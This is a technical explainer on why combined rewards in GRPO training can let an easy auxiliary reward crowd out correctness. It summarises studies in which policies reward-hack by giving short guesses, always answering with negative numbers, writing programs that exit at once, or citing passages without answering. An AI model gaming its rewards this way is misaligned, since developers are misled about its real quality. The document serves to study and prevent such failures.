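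A tie doesn't favour either answer. The drift comes from how often the policy writes each kind. Here is an invented group of 16 responses, scored only for correctness and format:

| Response | Number in the group | Sum of rewards | GRPO advantage of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and well formatted | 1 | 2 | 2.32 |
| Correct only | 1 | 1 | 0.26 |
| Well formatted only | 11 | 1 | 0.26 |
| Neither | 3 | 0 | −1.81 |

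The 11 wrong but tidy answers receive a total advantage of 2.84, compared with 2.58 for the two correct answers. To the extent that reinforcing one answer makes others of its kind more likely, training on this group strengthens tidy wrong answers more than correct ones.

The imbalance can reinforce itself. Once only 2% of a policy's answers are correct, a group of eight has a 15% chance of including a correct one. In the other 85% of groups, GRPO has no correct answer to compare with the wrong ones. Yuan and colleagues call this shortcut lock-in. In one of their runs, the combined reward rose by more than a third while accuracy fell by about two thirds.

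GRPO loses more information when it divides by the group's spread, which discards the size of the gap between two responses. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *GDPO* that, with two yes-or-no rewards and a group of two, a response that beats the other on both rewards gains no more than one that beats it on a single reward.

### Why the widest spread dominates

Write R for the sum of the channels' scores, σ for its standard deviation within a group, and σᵢ for the standard deviation of channel i. GRPO's advantage is A = (R − mean) / σ. Subtracting a mean and dividing by a positive number don't change a correlation, so for a large group

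corr(Rᵢ, A) = Cov(Rᵢ, R) / (σᵢσ) = ( σᵢ² + Σⱼ≠ᵢ Cov(Rᵢ, Rⱼ) ) / (σᵢσ)

The covariance, Cov, is positive if two scores tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. If the channels are uncorrelated, the sum over the other channels is zero and the correlation is σᵢ/σ. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) state this result as a theorem in *MO-GRPO*.

Suppose a helpfulness head has a standard deviation of 1.0, a safety head has a standard deviation of 0.1, and the two are uncorrelated and equally weighted. Their summed reward then has a standard deviation of σ = √(1.0² + 0.1²) = 1.005. The advantage has a correlation of 0.995 with helpfulness and 0.0995 with safety, so helpfulness accounts for 99% of its variance. A response two standard deviations safer than average gains 0.2 from the safety head. If it is also 0.3 standard deviations less helpful than average,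 it loses 0.3 from the helpfulness head. Its total reward is then 0.1 below average, so GRPO makes it less likely.

A tenfold weight on safety would correct this particular case, but a fixed weight can't adjust to changes in the relevant spread, which is the spread among responses to one prompt at one point in training. Leaving out GRPO's division doesn't help either, because the division scales both heads' contributions by the same number. *CorrGRPO* (2026) breaks the denominator in that division into a sum of variances and covariances. In its worked example, one reward has a variance of 14.17 out of a total of 15.55, or 91%.

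Channels in the same units can have very different spreads just because one task is harder. A yes-or-no channel with success rate p has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). This is 0.5 for a length limit that half the responses meet, and about 0.1 for a problem that the policy solves 1% of the time, so the length limit has five times the influence. It loses this influence once nearly every response meets it, but by then the policy may have stopped producing the long answers that sometimes solved the problem.

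### MO-GRPO and GDPO

MO-GRPO standardises each channel within the group before adding:

Aᴹᴼ = Σᵢ ( Rᵢ − mean(Rᵢ) ) / σᵢ

With K uncorrelated channels, each channel's correlation with the advantage is now 1/√K, which is 0.71 for two channels and 0.58 for three. In the group of 16 above, the correct but badly formatted answer would get 0.91 and each well-formatted wrong answer 0.20, because correctness was rarer than good formatting.

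Ichihara and colleagues first tested this on an artificial problem with 50 actions and three rewards, whose random noise had standard deviations of 10, 1 and 0.1. GRPO learned the two less noisy rewards slowly or not at all, while MO-GRPO learned all three. All three rewards favoured the same actions on average, so the test shows that a noisy reward can slow or prevent learning of the others, but not what happens when rewards conflict.

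The translation test comes closer to a real conflict. A policy translating English into Japanese was rewarded for translation quality, as scored by a learned network called BLEURT, and for how easy the Japanese was to read. GRPO raised the readability of a small Llama model's translations from 0.67 to 0.90, while BLEURT fell from 0.65 to 0.60. The policy had learned to avoid difficult Japanese words by writing in English. With MO-GRPO, BLEURT was 0.66 and readability was 0.69. GPT-4o-mini preferred the MO-GRPO policy to the untrained model in 68.8% of comparisons, against 35.6% for the GRPO policy.

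A better readability score would have prevented much of this. In a similar test with Chinese, 68.7% of the GRPO policy's outputs weren't in Chinese, compared with 5.6% for MO-GRPO. When Ichihara and colleagues added a large penalty for the wrong language, these figures fell to 1.2% and 0.6%, and GPT-4o-mini preferred the two policies to the untrained model at nearly equal rates, 71.5% and 74.0%.

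Giving each reward equal influence also doesn't guarantee that any of them improves. In a chat test, Ichihara and colleagues combined a learned reward model that favours long answers with a fixed rule that rewarded staying close to a reference length. GRPO raised a Qwen model's learned score from 5.55 to 5.81 but lowered its length score from 0.42 to 0.36. MO-GRPO ended at 5.51 and 0.44. Ichihara and colleagues consider this the right outcome when two important rewards oppose each other, but training barely changed either score.

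GDPO uses the same normalisation for each channel, multiplies the results by the head weights, and then standardises the totals across the whole batch of prompts so that adding channels doesn't make the updates larger. Liu and colleagues say that it also separates responses that GRPO treats as tied, but one of their examples doesn't show this. In it, three responses score (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on the other, so all three totals are 1 and GRPO gives no learning signal. Standardising each reward gives (0.71, 0.71, −1.41) and (−0.71, −0.71, 1.41), which cancel when added, so GDPO gives no learning signal for this group either.

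The GDPO paper uses only fixed rules as training rewards. On a tool-calling task that rewarded correct calls and correct format, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with GDPO reached 32.8% average accuracy and 80.7% correct formatting, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% with GRPO. When GRPO's division by the standard deviation was removed, the model never learned the format. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1, so one possible reason is that the division enlarges the format reward in groups where every response has the same correctness reward.

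In mathematics, one reward was for a correct answer and the other for staying within 4,000 tokens. The results on AIME, a hard competition, are the most revealing:

| Accuracy on AIME (%) | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8 | 23.1 | 29.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4 | 50.2 | 53.1 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7 | 54.6 | 56.9 |

GDPO did better than GRPO with every model, but every model was still less accurate than before training, although accuracy often rose on easier tests. Answers also became much shorter. With GDPO, the share of the 7B model's answers over the length limit fell from 85.6% to 0.2%. Liu and colleagues found that the smallest model earned nearly the whole length reward within about 100 steps under both methods, while its correctness dropped. Halving the weight on length barely changed how often the 7B model's answers ran over the limit.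 Normalising gives the harder reward more influence, but the policy still learns the easier one first.

### The covariance law

Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, derive a condition for whether a channel rises or falls. They start with an idealised training step that increases the combined reward s as much as possible, minus a penalty for changing the policy. The best new policy multiplies the probability p(y) of each response by exp(ηs(y)), where η is the step size, and rescales the probabilities to add up to one. For a small step this is approximately

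p⁺(y) ≈ p(y) · ( 1 + η(s(y) − s̄) )

where s̄ is the average combined reward. Multiplying both sides by channel m's score and summing over all responses gives the change in that channel's average:

change in rₘ ≈ η · Cov(rₘ, s)

The law says that a channel improves, to first order, only if its score covaries positively with the combined reward, averaged over prompts. "First order" means that terms in η² and beyond are small enough to ignore. The combined reward itself always rises, because its covariance with itself is its variance. For a weighted sum, the covariance is

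Cov(rₘ, s) = Σⱼ λⱼ · Cov(rₘ, rⱼ)

where λⱼ is the head weight of channel j.

Suppose correctness and brevity are continuous scores, correctness has a variance of 0.10, and its covariance with brevity is −0.12. With weights of 0.5 each, the covariance of correctness with the combined reward is 0.5 × 0.10 − 0.5 × 0.12 = −0.01, so correctness falls even though half the reward is for correctness. For correctness to rise, its weight w has to satisfy

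0.10w − 0.12(1 − w) > 0, so w > 0.12 / 0.22 ≈ 0.545

The law also shows why a channel with a narrow spread is more likely to fall. With two equally weighted channels, a channel falls when its correlation with the other is below −σₘ/σⱼ, where σₘ is its own spread and σⱼ is the other's. If the safety head has a spread of 0.1 and the helpfulness head has a spread of 1.0, the safety head falls when the correlation is below −0.1. If both channels are standardised first, neither can fall, because the correlation would have to be below −1. With three standardised channels, one can still fall.

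Two yes-or-no channels with equal weights would also be safe in the idealised step, since a negative covariance between them can't be larger in size than either one's variance. But that step adjusts the probability of every response separately, which a real policy can't do. It can't make only its correct answers more likely, because it can't identify them in advance. It can only make a way of answering more likely, and a way of answering has a success rate, which is a continuous score.

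This also explains how the sign can flip during training. Suppose one head gives 1 point for a correct answer, the other gives 1 point for a short answer, and the total reward is their sum. A policy can ramble, which gets neither reward; work the problem out, which is right 60% of the time but never short; or guess, which is always short but never right. The average rewards are 0, 0.6 and 1, respectively.

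| Rambling | Working out | Guessing | Average combined reward | Covariance of correctness with combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 15% | 5% | 0.14 | +0.041 |
| 20% | 50% | 30% | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0% | 50% | 50% | 0.80 | −0.060 |

Early on, most responses are rambling, so working the problem out earns well above the average reward and correctness rises. As rambling disappears, the average climbs, and once it passes 0.6, working the problem out earns less than average and correctness starts to fall. The rewards and weights stay the same throughout. A developer who checked the covariance only at the start would wrongly conclude that the weights were safe.

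Lu and Jiang trained three small models on rule-based rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity, combining the rewards in seven existing ways. On some models, every method neglected or harmed at least one objective. Yet the cosine similarities between the objectives' gradients, which are negative when two gradients conflict, stayed mostly at or above zero. This is puzzling, because a small step along the sum of non-conflicting gradients shouldn't make any objective worse. The similarities also drifted towards zero, so the noise of small batches may have hidden a weak but persistent conflict. The law is exact only for the idealised step. Lu and Jiang extend it to GRPO on the condition that the cap on each update removes only a small part of that update.

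### A theorem about two channels

The example with three ways of answering is a special case of a model from Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, a different team from the one behind ENCORE. They use it to prove that a policy can end up at the easier reward from any starting point. A response either earns the primary reward or doesn't, and the same goes for the auxiliary reward. Each way of answering has fixed chances:

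| | Both rewards | Primary only | Auxiliary only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | η | 0 | 1 − η | 0 |
| Working out | η | (1 − η)ρ | 0 | (1 − η)(1 − ρ) |
| Rambling | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In this model η is the chance that one response earns both rewards, so it measures how compatible they are. It no longer stands for a step size. ρ is the chance that working the problem out earns the primary reward when it doesn't earn both. In the earlier example η was 0 and ρ was 0.6.

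The theorem makes three assumptions:

1. The combined reward treats the channels alike, so swapping their scores changes nothing. One success earns more than none, and two earn at least as much as one.
2. Both η and ρ are below 1.
3. The policy consists of three probabilities, all above zero at the start. Training follows the average GRPO update, with no sampling noise, no cap on the update and no penalty for straying from the original policy.

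Under these conditions the probability of guessing tends to 1, even if the policy works out most problems at first. The proof compares guessing with working the problem out under the same random draws. In a fraction η of cases, both methods earn both rewards. In the rest, guessing always earns one reward, while working the problem out earns one with probability ρ and otherwise none. The rule gives the same credit for either reward, so guessing never earns less and sometimes earns more.

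In GRPO, if the other responses in a group stay the same, a higher reward never lowers a response's advantage. Guessing therefore has a higher average advantage than working out, which does at least as well as rambling. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so the average is positive for guessing and negative for rambling, and rambling dies out. Once only guessing and working out remain, guessing has a positive average advantage and working out a negative one, so the policy converges to guessing. The full proof needs more care because working out can gain on guessing for a while, as it did in the first row of the previous table.

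The plain sum satisfies the first assumption. The log-sigmoid reward of Wang, Nagpal and colleagues also does when the channels are yes-or-no and have the same reference. Each of its terms then takes only two values, and Li and colleagues point out that GRPO's normalisation makes the reward equivalent to the plain sum. The theorem doesn't cover unequal weights or a rule that gives reward only when both channels succeed.

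Guessing has the higher expected combined reward, by (1 − η)(1 − ρ) times the value of one success, so any method that maximises the reward should end up guessing. The fault is in the reward, and GRPO's normalisation doesn't correct it. The model also leaves out much of what training is for. The policy can't get better at working problems out, since ρ is fixed, and it can't learn to give answers that are reliably both short and right, which the plain sum would reward most.

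The takeover can also be slow. Li and colleagues calculated that with ρ = 0.9 and η = 0.1, a policy that starts out working out the answer 45% of the time and guessing 5% of the time reaches 99% guessing after 10,235 updates. With ρ = 0.5, η = 0.8 and a different starting policy, it takes a million. These updates aren't directly comparable to training steps for a language model, but a real run could end long before the policy reaches the theorem's limit.

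MO-GRPO falls outside the proof because its advantage depends on which reward a response earned. In the example that took 10,235 updates to reach guessing, MO-GRPO took 7,186. With η raised to 0.2, it kept working out answers when it began from the same start, but moved to guessing when it began at 50% working out and 20% guessing. MO-GRPO also collapsed onto the easier reward in later training runs.

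### Why a small weight may not help

A developer could give the auxiliary reward a small weight, but GRPO sometimes cancels it. Suppose all eight responses in a group are wrong and two of them are short. If brevity has a weight of λ, the short responses score λ and the others 0. The mean is 0.25λ and the standard deviation 0.433λ, so each short response has an advantage of

(λ − 0.25λ) / 0.433λ = 1.73

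whether λ is 1 or 0.001. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) derives the same cancellation for language models that act as agents over many steps. If a policy solves a problem 10% of the time, 43% of groups of eight contain no correct answer, and all of these groups push at full strength towards brevity.

Li and colleagues calculated how large the auxiliary weight can be, as a fraction of the primary weight, before the policy stops preferring to work problems out. These figures are for incompatible rewards (η = 0):

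| ρ | Without GRPO's division | GRPO, starting mostly with working out | GRPO, starting mostly with guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0 |

A value of 1 means that any auxiliary weight below the primary weight is safe, and 0 means that even an auxiliary weight one thousandth of the primary weight was too high. GRPO's division helps on easy problems but hurts on hard ones. Because real training data contains both, a single weight has to be low enough for the hardest problems, and there may be no such weight.

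### Reward hacking or a trade-off

Li and colleagues say multi-reward hacking occurs when the policy that maximises the combined reward is worse, by the developer's true standard, than some policy with a lower combined reward. Their definition doesn't require a fault in any channel.

Suppose the developer truly values a primary success at v_P and an auxiliary success at v_A. In the two-channel model, the true value lost when the policy guesses instead of working problems out is

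(1 − η)(ρ · v_P − v_A)

If only correctness matters, v_A is zero and guessing counts as hacking whenever ρ is above zero. If brevity matters too, guessing is hacking only when ρ · v_P is greater than v_A. With ρ = 0.6, a developer who values correctness twice as much as brevity loses overall when the policy guesses, since 0.6 × 2 is more than 1. For a developer who values correctness 1.5 times as much, 0.6 × 1.5 is 0.9, so guessing is the right trade by those values. If that developer still finds a chatbot that gives many short wrong answers unacceptable, the stated values were probably wrong.

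Because ρ varies between prompts, the same habit can be an acceptable tradeoff on problems the policy almost never solves but reward hacking on problems it could have solved. We can't tell which it is from the combined reward or the separate scores, because that depends on values that only the developer can supply.

### What a learned head's errors add

All four arguments hold even when the scores are perfectly accurate. Learned heads also make errors, and even random errors can increase a head's influence. Suppose two equally weighted heads score uncorrelated qualities, and the correct scores for each quality have a standard deviation of 0.3. If one head adds random errors with a standard deviation of 0.4, the standard deviation of its scores rises to 0.5. That head then supplies 74% of the variance in the combined reward, and its errors alone supply 47%.

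Normalising each head's scores limits a noisy head to an equal share of influence, but it amplifies noise when the responses don't differ in what a head measures. If 16 soup recipes are all equally safe, a safety head's scores might differ only by random errors of 0.01. Dividing by the standard deviation enlarges those errors until they count as much as real differences in helpfulness. Zihan Wang, Licheng Liu and colleagues prove a related result for GRPO with a single reward in *RAGEN-2* (2026). The lower bound on an update's noise, measured as mean squared error, is inversely proportional to the reward's variance, so a tenfold smaller standard deviation raises it a hundredfold. Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that equal influence can be a mistake when reward models differ in reliability.

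Systematic errors are worse, because a policy can learn to exploit them. In the example with three ways of answering, working problems out has a higher expected reward than guessing if correctness has more than 62.5% of the total weight. If a learned correctness head scores 40% of the guesses as correct because they sound confident, the required weight rises to 83.3%. If it scores 60% of them as correct, no weight on correctness is enough if brevity has any weight.

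The covariance law applies to true quality as well as to measured scores, so true correctness rises only if it covaries positively with the combined reward, including the heads' errors. If several heads share a bias towards length, their scores can all covary positively with the combined reward while true correctness covaries negatively with it, in which case every measured score rises as the answers become less correct.

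Yuan and colleagues trained policies on three of ArmoRM's learned heads, for helpfulness, correctness and coherence. The three scores were highly correlated, and training with equal weights raised all three. A Qwen model's average correctness score, for example, rose from 55.3 to 77.2 out of 100. The covariance law requires positive correlations for every channel to rise together, so learned heads may interfere with one another less than rules for correctness and brevity do. But the same ArmoRM heads graded the final policies, so the test couldn't distinguish better answers from answers that exploited an error the heads share.

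## Cases in which one reward crowded out another

Several teams have trained policies on combined rewards and found that the total reward rose while performance on the main task fell or failed to improve. Most of them used fixed rules as rewards. The exceptions are an experiment on cited answers, where trained networks did part of the scoring; an experiment with three of ArmoRM's heads; and two incidents at OpenAI, which has published little about how it computes its rewards.

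### Nine-token answers

Li and colleagues' theorem predicts a drift towards guessing, and they looked for it in two Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Both rewards were fixed rules. The primary reward was 1 for a correct answer to a hard mathematics problem, and the auxiliary reward was 1 for a response under 200 tokens. Responses had a hard limit of 512 tokens, and training lasted 500 steps. The main measure was pass@4, the share of 1,498 test problems on which at least one of four attempts is correct.

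When trained on correctness alone, the larger model reached a pass@4 of 0.634, with responses averaging 310 tokens. When trained on the average of the two rewards, it reached 0.220 with responses of 9 tokens, which is only enough for a number in an answer template. One test problem was to find the remainder when 46⁹²⁵ is divided by 21. After training on correctness, the smaller model worked through the problem in 205 tokens and correctly answered 4. After training on both rewards, it used 8 tokens and gave the wrong answer, 1.

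Extra attempts hardly helped the collapsed policy. It got 20.7% of single attempts right and solved 22.0% of the problems when given four attempts, presumably because it kept making the same guess. The policy trained on correctness got 50.3% of single attempts right and solved 63.4% of the problems with four.

The untrained 4B model had a pass@4 of only 0.076, so "collapse" here does not necessarily mean that accuracy fell. The model's responses averaged 497 tokens, and the token limit probably cut most of them off before they reached an answer. A guess that is right one time in five scores better than an unfinished solution, so the move to short answers may at first have raised accuracy. The harm was that the policy never learned to solve problems within the limit, even though the same model was capable of it.

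A second auxiliary reward imitated a faulty grader. It gave 1 point for any negative final answer, though the correct answer is negative for only about 5% of the problems. With equal weights, both models ended up giving negative answers at least 99.9% of the time, and their pass@4 fell below that of the untrained models.

### Weights, constraints and normalisation

Li and colleagues repeated all this with other ways of combining the two rewards. The figures are pass@4.

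| | 1.7B, brevity | 4B, brevity | 1.7B, negative answers | 4B, negative answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.140 | 0.076 | 0.140 | 0.076 |
| Correctness only | 0.481 | 0.634 | 0.481 | 0.634 |
| Equal weights | 0.138 | 0.220 | 0.026 | 0.041 |
| Weights 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.202 | 0.213 | 0.040 | **0.616** |
| Lower of the two rewards | 0.142 | 0.219 | 0.387 | 0.051 |
| Lagrangian constraint | 0.140 | 0.222 | 0.035 | 0.040 |
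| MO-GRPO | 0.151 | 0.217 | 0.033 | 0.021 |
| Equal weights, no division by the spread | 0.174 | 0.212 | 0.036 | 0.039 |

The failures have different causes. With equal weights, guessing gets a higher reward. On the brevity task, the collapsed 4B policy received an average reward of (0.207 + 1.000) / 2 = 0.60, while the policy trained on correctness would have received (0.503 + 0.199) / 2 = 0.35.

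With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, that explanation no longer works. The collapsed policy was right on 20% of single attempts and always short, which earns 0.9 × 0.200 + 0.1 × 1.000 = 0.28. The policy trained on correctness would have earned 0.9 × 0.503 + 0.1 × 0.199 = 0.47. The new weights had therefore corrected the reward, but GRPO still ended at a policy that earned much less than the same model could have reached. The smaller model's two collapses under these weights show the same pattern. A likely cause is GRPO's division by the spread, which cancels the effect of a small weight in any group without a correct answer.

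Li and colleagues also tried auxiliary weights from 0.1 to 0.5 on the smaller model with the negative-answer reward. A smaller weight delayed the collapse, but every run ended with nearly all answers negative and 2% to 3% accuracy, compared with 31% for training on correctness alone.

The exception is the 4B model with the negative-answer reward, where weights of 0.9 and 0.1 kept the auxiliary reward from crowding out correctness. Only 4.1% of its answers were negative, about the same as after training on correctness alone. A method that ignores the auxiliary reward in a random half of the groups also worked in this setting but failed in the other three. Perhaps the larger model learned the mathematics so quickly that few groups lacked a correct answer by the time it might have discovered that negative answers earned reward. But the same weights failed on the same model when the auxiliary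 reward was for brevity, so a developer couldn't have reused them there. Longer training might also have led to a collapse. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with equal weights kept up with its correctness-only counterpart for most of the run and then fell to an accuracy of 4.4%.

Policies trained on the lower of the two rewards still neglected correctness, even though a response earns nothing unless it satisfies both. With the negative-answer reward, this rule gives a reward only on the 5% of problems whose answer is negative. The policy therefore loses nothing by answering every other problem with a negative number, and the 4B model did so 76% of the time. On the brevity task, the rule rewards exactly the intended behavior, a short and correct answer, but the policy still settled on guessing. Its responses were both short and correct in 20.5% of attempts, compared with 33.2% for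 a policy trained with the gated reward that Li and colleagues propose, so the lower-of-two run stopped well below the maximum of its own reward.

A Lagrangian constraint replaces the fixed auxiliary weight with one that adjusts during training. The target in these runs was for half of the responses to earn the auxiliary reward. The weight started at 0.5, rose while the policy was below the target and fell while it was above. Once the policy passed the target, the weight dropped to zero within about twenty steps, and training continued with correctness as the only reward, but the responses stayed at nine tokens. I find this failure the most informative because removing the harmful reward didn't undo the harm. A policy that only guesses never writes a worked solution, so GRPO has none to reinforce. The negative-answer runs are a less fair test of the method, since only 5% of the answers should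 be negative and nobody would sensibly set a target of half.

MO-GRPO, which normalises each reward separately, collapsed in all four settings. A version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the spread also collapsed in all four, which suggests that the division isn't the only cause.

In the equal-weight runs, Li and colleagues also added a penalty for straying from the original model. The policies still collapsed with a coefficient of 0.01, and with a coefficient of 1 they stayed close to the original model and learned almost nothing. The two coefficients differ by a factor of 100, so these runs could have missed a useful value in between.

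### Other models, and the role of chance

Two Llama models give clearer evidence of a loss, because they could already solve most of their problems before training. Li and colleagues gave them an easier set of problems and a limit of 1,024 tokens. The untrained eight-billion-parameter model had a pass@4 of 0.873, and correctness training raised it to 0.926. With equal weights on correctness and negative answers, pass@4 fell to 0.075 for this model and from 0.811 to 0.081 for the three-billion-parameter model. Apart from their own gated reward, they tried seven ways of combining the rewards on these models, and none kept pass@4 above 0.24.

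The brevity reward did less harm to the Llama models, even though its threshold was only 128 tokens. Some policies ended up guessing in 6 to 8 tokens and got 26% to 29% of single attempts right. Others learned to reason within 128 tokens and stayed 55% to 62% accurate, compared with 76.6% after training on correctness. The Lagrangian constraint, which had failed badly on Qwen, kept accuracy above 60% on both Llama models.

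With yes-or-no rewards, the log-sigmoid reward and the plain sum produce identical GRPO advantages, so training on one repeats training on the other. Yet on the 8B Llama model with the brevity reward, the plain-sum run kept its reasoning and the log-sigmoid run collapsed. The difference must come from chance, such as which responses the policy happened to sample early on. Single runs near the edge of collapse are therefore weak evidence about which method is better, but chance can hardly explain failures as uniform as those with negative answers.

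The 30B model never stabilized with the brevity reward, which for this model required responses of fewer than 512 tokens. Its median response length fell from 586 tokens to 9 early in training, recovered, and then kept fluctuating. It finished with an accuracy of 57.9%, compared with 70.8% when trained on correctness.

When Li and colleagues trained the Qwen models on all three rewards at once, the policies learned first to be brief and then to answer with negative numbers. Both models ended with accuracy below 2%.

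Accuracy alone doesn't always reveal a collapse. Li and colleagues trained the smaller Llama model on the hard problems, of which it could initially solve about 6%. The policy with equal weights ended up writing 8-token guesses, yet its accuracy rose steadily to 17.2%, not far below the 20.1% from correctness training.

### Programs that exit at once

In the programming experiments, the primary reward was 1 for a program that passed every test. One auxiliary reward was for running in under 60 milliseconds, which some correct programs can do. The other was for finishing within 3 milliseconds, which no correct program in the test set managed. These are the pass@4 figures on 185 problems:

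| | 1.7B, under 60 ms | 4B, under 60 ms | 1.7B, under 3 ms | 4B, under 3 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.176 | 0.459 | 0.176 | 0.459 |
| Correctness only | 0.325 | 0.593 | 0.325 | 0.593 |
| Equal weights | 0.096 | 0.350 | 0.000 | 0.108 |
| MO-GRPO | 0.148 | 0.372 | 0.016 | 0.123 |

All the combined rewards left the policies worse than the untrained models, so the length limit can't account for these results. In the examples that Li and colleagues print, the program outputs a constant without reading its input. This behavior was easy to discover, since 64% of the programs written by the untrained 1.7B model already exited within 3 milliseconds, presumably because many crashed.

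The 60-millisecond run on the larger model is harder to judge. Its pass@4 was 0.350, compared with 0.593 for correctness training, but the share of programs that were both correct and faster than a human reference solution rose from 16.4% to 20.1%. A developer who can test every program and discard the incorrect ones might prefer that policy.

### Format and length against accuracy

Yuan and colleagues used a far more lenient length rule in their mathematics experiments. It gave full marks to responses of up to 2,800 tokens, and the reward then fell to zero at 3,000. A second rule gave 1 point for putting the reasoning and the answer inside the right tags, and a third gave 1 point for a correct answer.

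With equal weights, the combined reward of a Qwen3-4B policy rose from 1.445 to 1.973 between training steps 35 and 40, while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The gain came from format and length, whose combined reward (the total minus accuracy) rose from 1.187 to 1.883 out of a possible 2.

Responses became much shorter, although the rules did not favour 200 tokens over 2,000. This is probably because a response that hits the limit loses both the length reward and the format reward, since it never closes its last tag. Format and length then act almost like a single reward with twice the weight of accuracy, and the surest way to earn it is to stay well below the limit. *COPO* (2025) describes the same rapid shift from correct reasoning to correct format, and adds that learning then stops because all the responses in a group earn the same reward.

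Yuan and colleagues tested the finished policies on three sets of competition and textbook problems. All the trained policies here had fixed weights.

| Qwen3-4B | MATH-500 | AMC | AIME | Average accuracy | Format | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 86.4 | 55.3 | 26.0 | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 |
| GRPO, equal weights | 72.0 | 33.8 | 6.8 | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 |
| GRPO, double weight on accuracy | 80.2 | 45.4 | 12.2 | 45.9 | 97.2 | 97.1 |
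| GDPO, equal weights | 84.6 | 53.0 | 20.0 | 52.5 | 86.2 | 85.8 |
| PPO, equal weights | 86.4 | 56.6 | 20.0 | 54.3 | 53.5 | 55.8 |

The GRPO policy's average score across accuracy, format and length rose from 46.0 to 75.4, so tracking only the average would have hidden the drop in accuracy. Giving accuracy twice the weight of each other reward recovered less than half of the lost accuracy. PPO lost very little accuracy, but it also improved much less on format and not at all on length, so it may have protected accuracy mainly by learning the easy rewards more slowly.

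These are single runs, and AIME has only 30 distinct problems, so the drop from 26.0 to 6.8 amounts to about six problems. Scores also fell on the two larger tests.

By contrast, DeepSeek-Math-7B, a weaker starting model with no chat training, improved from an average of 8.5% to 15.9% after training with equal weights. It had little accuracy to lose, and learning to finish its answers in the right format may have helped. Its AIME score still fell from 0.6% to zero.

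### Citations without answers

Yuan and colleagues also trained policies to answer questions from three retrieved passages and cite them, with one reward for correctness and one for citation quality. The citation score came from a network trained to predict whether a passage supports a claim. The same kind of network scored correctness on ELI5, a set of questions that call for long explanations. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, a fixed rule checked whether the response contained the expected short answers. Some of these rewards were learned, but they weren't heads on a shared backbone.

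| | ASQA, correctness | ASQA, citations | ELI5, correctness | ELI5, citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 52.1 | 57.9 | 22.2 | 39.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, equal weights | 58.8 | 82.8 | 18.0 | 44.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 45.8 | 54.7 | 21.7 | 38.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, equal weights | 60.0 | 90.3 | 14.8 | 71.7 |

Both scores rose on ASQA. ELI5 was the only dataset where citations improved but correctness fell. Its test had 200 questions, so Qwen's four-point drop in correctness could be noise. Llama's seven-point drop, alongside a 33-point gain in citations, is more convincing evidence of a trade-off. In one example, the passages name the right answer, Rob Davies. The response cites the relevant passage and fluently describes the Department of Trade and Industry but never mentions him. Copying and citing a passage is easier than working out which name in it answers the question.

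### Seven methods on three small models

Lu and Jiang tested seven established weighting methods, including a fixed weighted sum, GradNorm, MGDA and a Lagrangian constraint. They used Qwen models of 1.5 to 1.7 billion parameters, trained on mathematics problems under fixed rules for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. They report training curves but no table of final scores, so the comparison is only qualitative.

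The methods that failed, and the rewards they neglected, varied by model. On the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, GradNorm quickly sacrificed accuracy for conciseness and clarity. On the instruction-tuned version, the fixed weighted sum and a method that adjusts the weights during training did the same. PAMA, an adaptation of MGDA to language models, preserved the instruction-tuned version's accuracy but neglected the other two goals. Qwen3-1.7B could improve on all three with the same methods.

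The Lagrangian constraint favoured accuracy too heavily here, the reverse of its effect on Li and colleagues' Qwen models. The starting weights may explain the difference. Lu and Jiang started the auxiliary weights at zero, and their settings let each weight grow by at most 0.009 per step, so the policy had time to learn the mathematics first. Li and colleagues started at 0.5, and the policy had learned to guess before the weight came down. The two experiments differ in other ways too, but the order in which a policy encounters its rewards is worth testing directly.

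To explain why the model matters, Lu and Jiang use a condition from optimisation theory, the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality:

½ ‖∇V‖² ≥ μ · ( V* − V )

V is the policy's average combined reward, V* is the highest value it could reach, and ‖∇V‖ is the length of the gradient. If μ is positive, the gradient can be zero only at the best policy, so training can't get stuck at a worse one. Lu and Jiang derive a formula for μ and use it to identify three dangers: the model may give too little probability to the best response, the combined reward may hardly distinguish the best response from the others, and the gradients from different tokens may cancel out.

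All three are plausible, but the theorem doesn't establish that they account for the difference between these models. For responses of 1,024 tokens, the formula can give a positive μ only if the model assigns a probability of about 6% or more to one exact text before training, which few models would do. The proof also assumes a single best response, whereas with yes-or-no rewards many responses earn the maximum reward. As Lu and Jiang point out, a positive μ only guarantees that the combined reward reaches its maximum. If a policy that guesses achieves that maximum, the guarantee makes the outcome worse.

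Their covariance law offers a simpler explanation, because the covariances depend on the responses each model writes. One model's correct solutions may already be short and clear, while another's may be correct only when they are long and rambling. The same rewards and weights would then improve accuracy in the first model and reduce it in the second.

### Three of ArmoRM's heads

Yuan and colleagues ran the closest test of learned heads, using ArmoRM's scores for helpfulness, correctness and coherence as rewards. They gave the three scores equal, fixed weights, trained two policies with GRPO on about 10,000 prompts, and evaluated them on prompts from three chat benchmarks.

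| | Helpfulness | Correctness | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 55.1 | 55.3 | 63.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained | 78.5 | 77.2 | 81.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 77.3 | 76.4 | 79.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 80.4 | 79.0 | 83.6 |

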